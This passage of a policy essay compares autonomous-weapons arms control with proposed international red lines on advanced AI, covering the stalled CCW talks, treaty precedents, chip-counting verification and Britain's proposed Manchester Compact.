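Ties to AI companies also cause friction between the movements. The Global Call's signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The organisers want to build on companies' voluntary commitments, which makes sense if the most dangerous systems will come from those companies. The groups behind the June appeal see the same companies as suppliers to armies that may be committing crimes. Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop* calls AI "the new gunpowder", and the appeal warns executives to consider their legal liability before signing defence contracts.

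Campaigners might fairly ask how far they can rely on the business leaders who signed the 2017 letter. Google, which owns Hassabis's laboratory, now has a contract to develop AI for the Pentagon, and Musk's company xAI agreed in February 2026 to work on classified systems, though neither deal necessarily contradicts a letter about autonomous weapons. Ordinary employees seem to be easier allies. Amnesty International's June appeal mentions approvingly that more than 560 Google employees had asked their chief executive in April to keep the company's AI out of classified military operations.

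The movements also make different arguments, which can lead to different treaties. Russell came to think that the weapons campaign had made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidental attacks on civilians. If accuracy is the problem, better software solves it, and governments can then claim that autonomous weapons protect civilians. He thought the larger danger was that the weapons would work and let a few people kill very many others.

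In late 2019, Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they considered banning only weapons below a certain weight and explosive charge. The model was an 1868 declaration that banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Such a rule would ban swarms of small drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft. It would do most of what someone worried mainly about mass killing needs from a treaty. But an autonomous tank could still select which people to shoot, so the rule would fail the campaign's test of human dignity.

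Russell saw this drawback too. He thought the compromise would be better than nothing, but preferred a total ban, partly because the moral simplicity of the bans on chemical and biological weapons had helped make them effective. The two movements also borrow each other's arguments. Stop Killer Robots, for example, reminded the summit in Spain that the keepers of the Doomsday Clock had listed disruptive technologies among the reasons why the world is closer to catastrophe than ever.

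### Red lines on human rights grounds

Some rights groups have adopted red lines but not the catastrophe campaigns' reasons for them. Global Partners Digital, for example, described the harm in July 2026 as "not a distant risk but a present reality". In its account, people lose control when they trust a fabricated answer or cannot resist a manipulative chatbot. A laboratory might cause this kind of loss even if it could shut down its model at any moment.

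The group argues that these red lines would create no new obligations. Human rights law already requires states to show that any restriction on rights is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and some uses of AI can never pass that test. The group therefore wants governments to commit to red lines as part of duties they have already accepted, and companies to build them into their products from the start. This should make the proposal easier to defend than a new treaty. However, Russia starts from a similar premise about the laws of war and concludes that no new rules on weapons are needed.

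The same legal basis makes it harder to extend the group's red lines to advanced AI. Predictive policing, which is on its list, affects identifiable people, who can complain to a court. A model that could copy itself but is still on its developer's servers has not yet violated anybody's rights. A lawyer could argue that states' duty to protect life against foreseeable dangers covers such a model, but Global Partners Digital does not make that argument. It does ask the UN's new scientific panel on AI to prioritise evidence on high-risk capabilities as well as uses, a subject the Global Call's organisers also want the panel to study.

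## What the weapons talks suggest about the prospects for AI red lines

The Global Call gave governments about 15 months to agree on red lines for AI. Governments negotiated the treaty against landmines in 14 months and the one against cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives) in 15, but talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for thirteen years. The deadline probably matters less than which governments have to agree.

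### Reasons for pessimism

The states that lead in a technology usually have the least reason to limit it, and in Geneva any one of them can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this happened in November. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the account is detailed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol. By Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, with weaker wording beside them, and by 3:30 on Saturday morning the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" were gone. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted in favour of a binding treaty would have won under a two-thirds rule.

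The United States and China lead in advanced AI, and the American government objected to international control when the Global Call appeared. A proposal for red lines would probably stall in any forum that works by consensus, as the proposed ban on autonomous weapons did.

Weapons negotiators also spent years on definitions. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) attributes the slow progress in Geneva particularly to disputes over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and what "meaningful human control" means. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), states were still widely divided over what should be prohibited. Negotiators on AI red lines would have to define superintelligence, or decide how much a system may improve itself before the improvement counts as "great".

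However, the thirteen years make this problem look worse than it was. The expert group has usually met for around ten days a year over about ten years, or roughly a hundred working days in total. Even a Peruvian ambassador's proposed timetable for finishing a treaty by 2028 allowed only fifteen days a year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The experts also agreed on a definition within three years of being told to draft one.

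Software is harder to check than most things that arms control has covered. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that a government can count a rival's ships and tanks but can't easily tell whose swarming software is better. He was explaining why AI might make wars more likely, but a treaty inspector would face a similar difficulty. Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because armies have too much to gain from speed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks AI researchers to develop ways of verifying limits on military AI, and cites the Pugwash conferences, where scientists worked to reduce the role of nuclear arms.

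Meanwhile, the use of autonomous weapons, mostly drones, is growing in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, according to Deen. This is probably an overstatement, because Scharre says that people still control most of the drones in Ukraine remotely. Even campaigners say that drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances, according to ABC News. A treaty could therefore still come before most of the use, but armies would already have spent a great deal of money on the weapons. Advanced AI is also spreading ahead of any agreement, and faster, since companies release new models every few months. Each business that comes to depend on these models gives its government another reason not to interfere.

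### Treaties made outside the consensus forums

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions both followed failures at the CCW. Its first review conference produced a complicated protocol on mines that fell far short of a ban. In October 1996, 75 governments that wanted a ban met in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. That December, 121 states did so. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions in 2006, announcing its own negotiations on the last day of that year's CCW review conference, a few months after Israel had used the weapons heavily in Lebanon.

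Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) explains why these talks went so quickly. Only governments that had signed a declaration committing them to the goal could take full part in the final negotiations, though others could observe. Changes to the text needed a two-thirds majority, so no single government could block them. Neither conference had to vote, but the possibility of a vote encouraged governments to compromise.

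The third precedent is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly voted in 2016 to start negotiations on it, against the wishes of the nuclear powers.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Stand-alone, led by Canada | Stand-alone, led by Norway | General Assembly |
| Time from launch to treaty | 14 months | 15 months | About 7 months |
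| States in the final negotiations | 120 | 107 | 124 |
| Parties in late 2022 | 164 | 110 | 68 |
| Outside the treaty | China, Russia, United States and others | China, Russia, United States and others | All nuclear-armed states |
| Weapons destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 99% of members' declared stocks | None |

The Global Call's fifteen-month deadline was therefore not absurd. But the periods in the table begin when a group of governments had already agreed on what they wanted, after years of campaigning and failed talks. No government has yet done for AI red lines what Canada did for landmines. Even if the organisers achieved their more modest hope, a joint statement by willing ministers launching negotiations, they would only reach the point where the periods in the table begin.

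### Two ways out of Geneva

In 2022 Human Rights Watch advised governments to take autonomous weapons out of the CCW by one of these two routes.

In a stand-alone process, a few governments invite others that share their aim. These governments can set a deadline, and campaigners can take part almost as equals. During the cluster munitions talks, campaigners and people injured by the weapons spoke throughout, though they could not formally propose wording. The main drawback is that a treaty from outside the UN has less authority with some governments. Human Rights Watch replies that the landmine treaty has more members than the CCW.

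The General Assembly gives a treaty more standing and includes every UN member from the start. A majority can open negotiations, and opponents may attend but cannot veto the result. In 2017 the Netherlands voted against the final text of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the conference adopted it anyway. However, campaigners and the Red Cross were shut out of the meetings that settled the wording.

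On either route, a strict treaty is easier to write without the major powers. The United States joined the landmine talks and asked for a geographical exception, which the campaigners helped defeat, and it then stayed out of the treaty. In the nuclear talks, the absence of the nuclear powers removed the main opposition to a complete ban, but it also meant that no participating country had nuclear weapons to give up.

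Some governments privately told Human Rights Watch that leaving the CCW might look like bad faith, or that they wanted the military powers involved. They stayed for four more years, and the talks made some progress in that time. Russia and the United States accepted a common text in September 2026, which another forum could use as a first draft. Support for a treaty also grew, from just over 70 states in 2022 to 98 among CCW members alone.

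A failed conference can justify moving the talks to another forum, and the argument for doing so is stronger now than it was in 2022. But some government still has to offer to host the talks, pay for them and accept friction with its allies. Norway announced a new process in 2006, but press accounts of the last night in Geneva do not mention any government doing the same. The new date of 2028 also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait.

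### What a treaty does without the leading powers

A weapons treaty can affect countries that never join it. Members are forbidden to help anyone use the weapon, which makes joint operations awkward for their allies, and the stigma forces an army that uses it to defend itself in public. According to Just Security (2023), this stigma is why the United States had used cluster munitions only once since 2003, in an attack in Yemen. Human Rights Watch says no member of the cluster munitions treaty was known to have used them since its adoption.

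The stigma is weakest in a large war, when armies want the weapons most. Russia and Ukraine, both outside the treaty, have used cluster munitions since 2022, causing hundreds of civilian casualties. The May 2023 article in Just Security cited NATO countries' refusal to supply them to Ukraine as a reassuring sign. Two months later the United States agreed to send them. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would come under the same pressure. It would probably still reduce the weapons' use, particularly by police forces and by armies that aren't fighting for survival.

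Each country that stops using mines makes some fields safer, whatever its neighbours do. But signing a treaty does not protect a country from loss of control of AI, because the danger is concentrated in a few places.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two leading countries each have a 4% chance of losing control of a disastrous AI system in the next decade, and that eight countries further behind each have a 0.1% chance. The total risk is about 8.6%. If only the eight sign a treaty and keep to it, the risk falls to 7.8%. If only the two leaders do, it falls to 0.8%. Judged by membership, the eight-country treaty would look four times as successful, but it would reduce the risk by about a tenth as much.

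A treaty among smaller countries could still do some good. It might discourage investors and researchers, or give the leaders a text to join after a frightening accident. Some smaller countries also make things that the leaders need, which gives them a kind of leverage that mine-ban campaigners never had over Russia. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only manufacturer of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But using that leverage would mean an economic confrontation with the United States or China, which is much harder than signing a treaty.

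### Where advanced AI is easier to limit, and where it is harder

The comparison with weapons does not point in one direction.

| | Autonomous weapons | Most advanced AI | Easier to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can build it | Many armies and companies | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Advanced AI |
| What outsiders can see | Drones, but not their software | Large data centres | Advanced AI |
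| Who is in danger | Mainly the enemy and nearby civilians | Everyone, including the developer's country | Advanced AI, if leaders believe it |
| Value outside war | Small | Enormous | Weapons |
| Where the limit lies | A common text since September 2026 | No agreed threshold | Weapons |
| Victims so far | Few confirmed cases | None widely accepted from loss of control | Weapons, slightly |

The small number of developers is an advantage. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that arms control becomes harder to sustain when more actors can obtain a technology and when one country's cheating gives the others a reason to cheat. But the advantage may not last, because better chips and methods make any given level of ability cheaper to reach every year.

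The shared danger could matter even more. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, argues that no government that understood this would build it. Even North Korea, which broke international rules to get nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die either. Autonomous weapons are different because they mainly threaten whoever they are aimed at.

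But this works only if leaders think the odds are very bad. The website accepts that a reckless government might gamble if it expected a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction. Many officials probably think the odds are better than that, and a leader who expects a rival to build the system anyway may accept worse odds. So the argument shows how an agreement could hold once governments were frightened, but not how they would become frightened.

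The website proposes military force against countries that refuse, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. That precedent is not very reassuring, since the United States was at war with Iran eight months later. Nor could any coalition treat the United States or China in this way without risking the kind of catastrophe it wanted to prevent.

AI's commercial value is probably the largest obstacle to red lines. Landmines have almost no use outside armies, but the technology behind advanced AI is also used to write software and help find medicines. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* concludes that broad bans on AI are unlikely to succeed for this reason. Red lines are narrower. Few companies would lose customers if they could not sell a chatbot that copies itself without permission, but a limit on the most capable models would cost them far more.

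The lack of victims also makes campaigning harder. People who had lost limbs to mines and cluster munitions spoke to the diplomats who were writing the treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which governments shut down and delete every copy of a dangerous AI system, treat the episode as a "warning shot" and agree to restrict training. Such an accident would be lucky, because it would have to frighten everybody and still be survivable. The ban on blinding lasers did not need victims, but armies had little use for those lasers.

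### Counting chips

Training the largest AI models takes enormous numbers of chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore expects checks on large data centres to be fairly straightforward, because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. Smaller sites are harder to check. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls finding undeclared sites a critical challenge, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one under the sea on the scale needed.

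*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, shows what such a limit might look like. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, and further training of an existing model with more than 10^23. Governments would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

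An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them running at full speed would take about two years to reach the first limit, 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is of little use for training a large model from scratch. The same chips would reach the second limit, 10^23, in about ten weeks. Chips run more slowly in practice, but somebody who had obtained a powerful model could still break the second limit within months on unmonitored hardware.

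The drafters call their numbers guesses. Their ban would start at a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's 2023 order only required a report, so experts have no common threshold. The draft does include a way to avoid ten years of argument over the threshold. The head of a new international agency could change the limits immediately for thirty days, after which a 15-member council would decide by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the council but no veto. Diplomats in Geneva, by contrast, had to agree unanimously on every word. However, it is hard to imagine Russia or the United States giving up its veto over such an important industry.

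*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that, for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement, the strongest widely used inspection system has had no known major failure. The author, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, draws "qualified optimism" from this about limits on AI development that needs a lot of computing power. But weaker early systems did fail significantly, and nuclear inspectors had half a century to improve, while AI inspectors may have much less time.

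Counting chips would also not verify most of what the Global Call asks for, because inspectors would still have to test the models themselves, with the developers' cooperation. A cap on computing power is the easiest limit to check, but it is closer to the demand of the superintelligence statement, which would require companies and governments to give up the most.

### What governments proposed in late 2026

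On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and wants to use it to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
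- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is close to what the Global Call means by human control, but Burnham did not propose to ban anything. The guardrail may also require more than he intended. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. If so, a government that applied the guardrail literally might have to stop companies from building such systems until someone had that proof.

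One clear advantage of the G20 over a stand-alone process is that the United States and China both belong to it. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of both countries. But the G20 works by consensus, Russia is a member, and G20 declarations are not treaties. Objections could therefore weaken the compact little by little, as they did the text in Geneva.

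Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This would keep British companies from facing stricter rules than their rivals. But if the talks take as long as those on autonomous weapons, Britain could wait many years for both the agreement and the law. A country can legislate first, as Belgium did when it passed its own ban on landmines in 1995, before the Ottawa talks began.

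The announcement of the compact deals with how companies develop models, and with a recent cyberattack on the British welfare ministry that AI tools had probably made possible. It does not mention weapons or any military use of AI. The measures other leaders requested in September also mainly concern developers. Guterres wants action on both subjects but treats them separately.

Britain itself had resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva earlier in November, according to EU diplomats. The first guardrail, read literally, would also apply to an army's targeting software. But an army could answer that a system like Lavender did what its officers wanted and that they were free to step in at any time.
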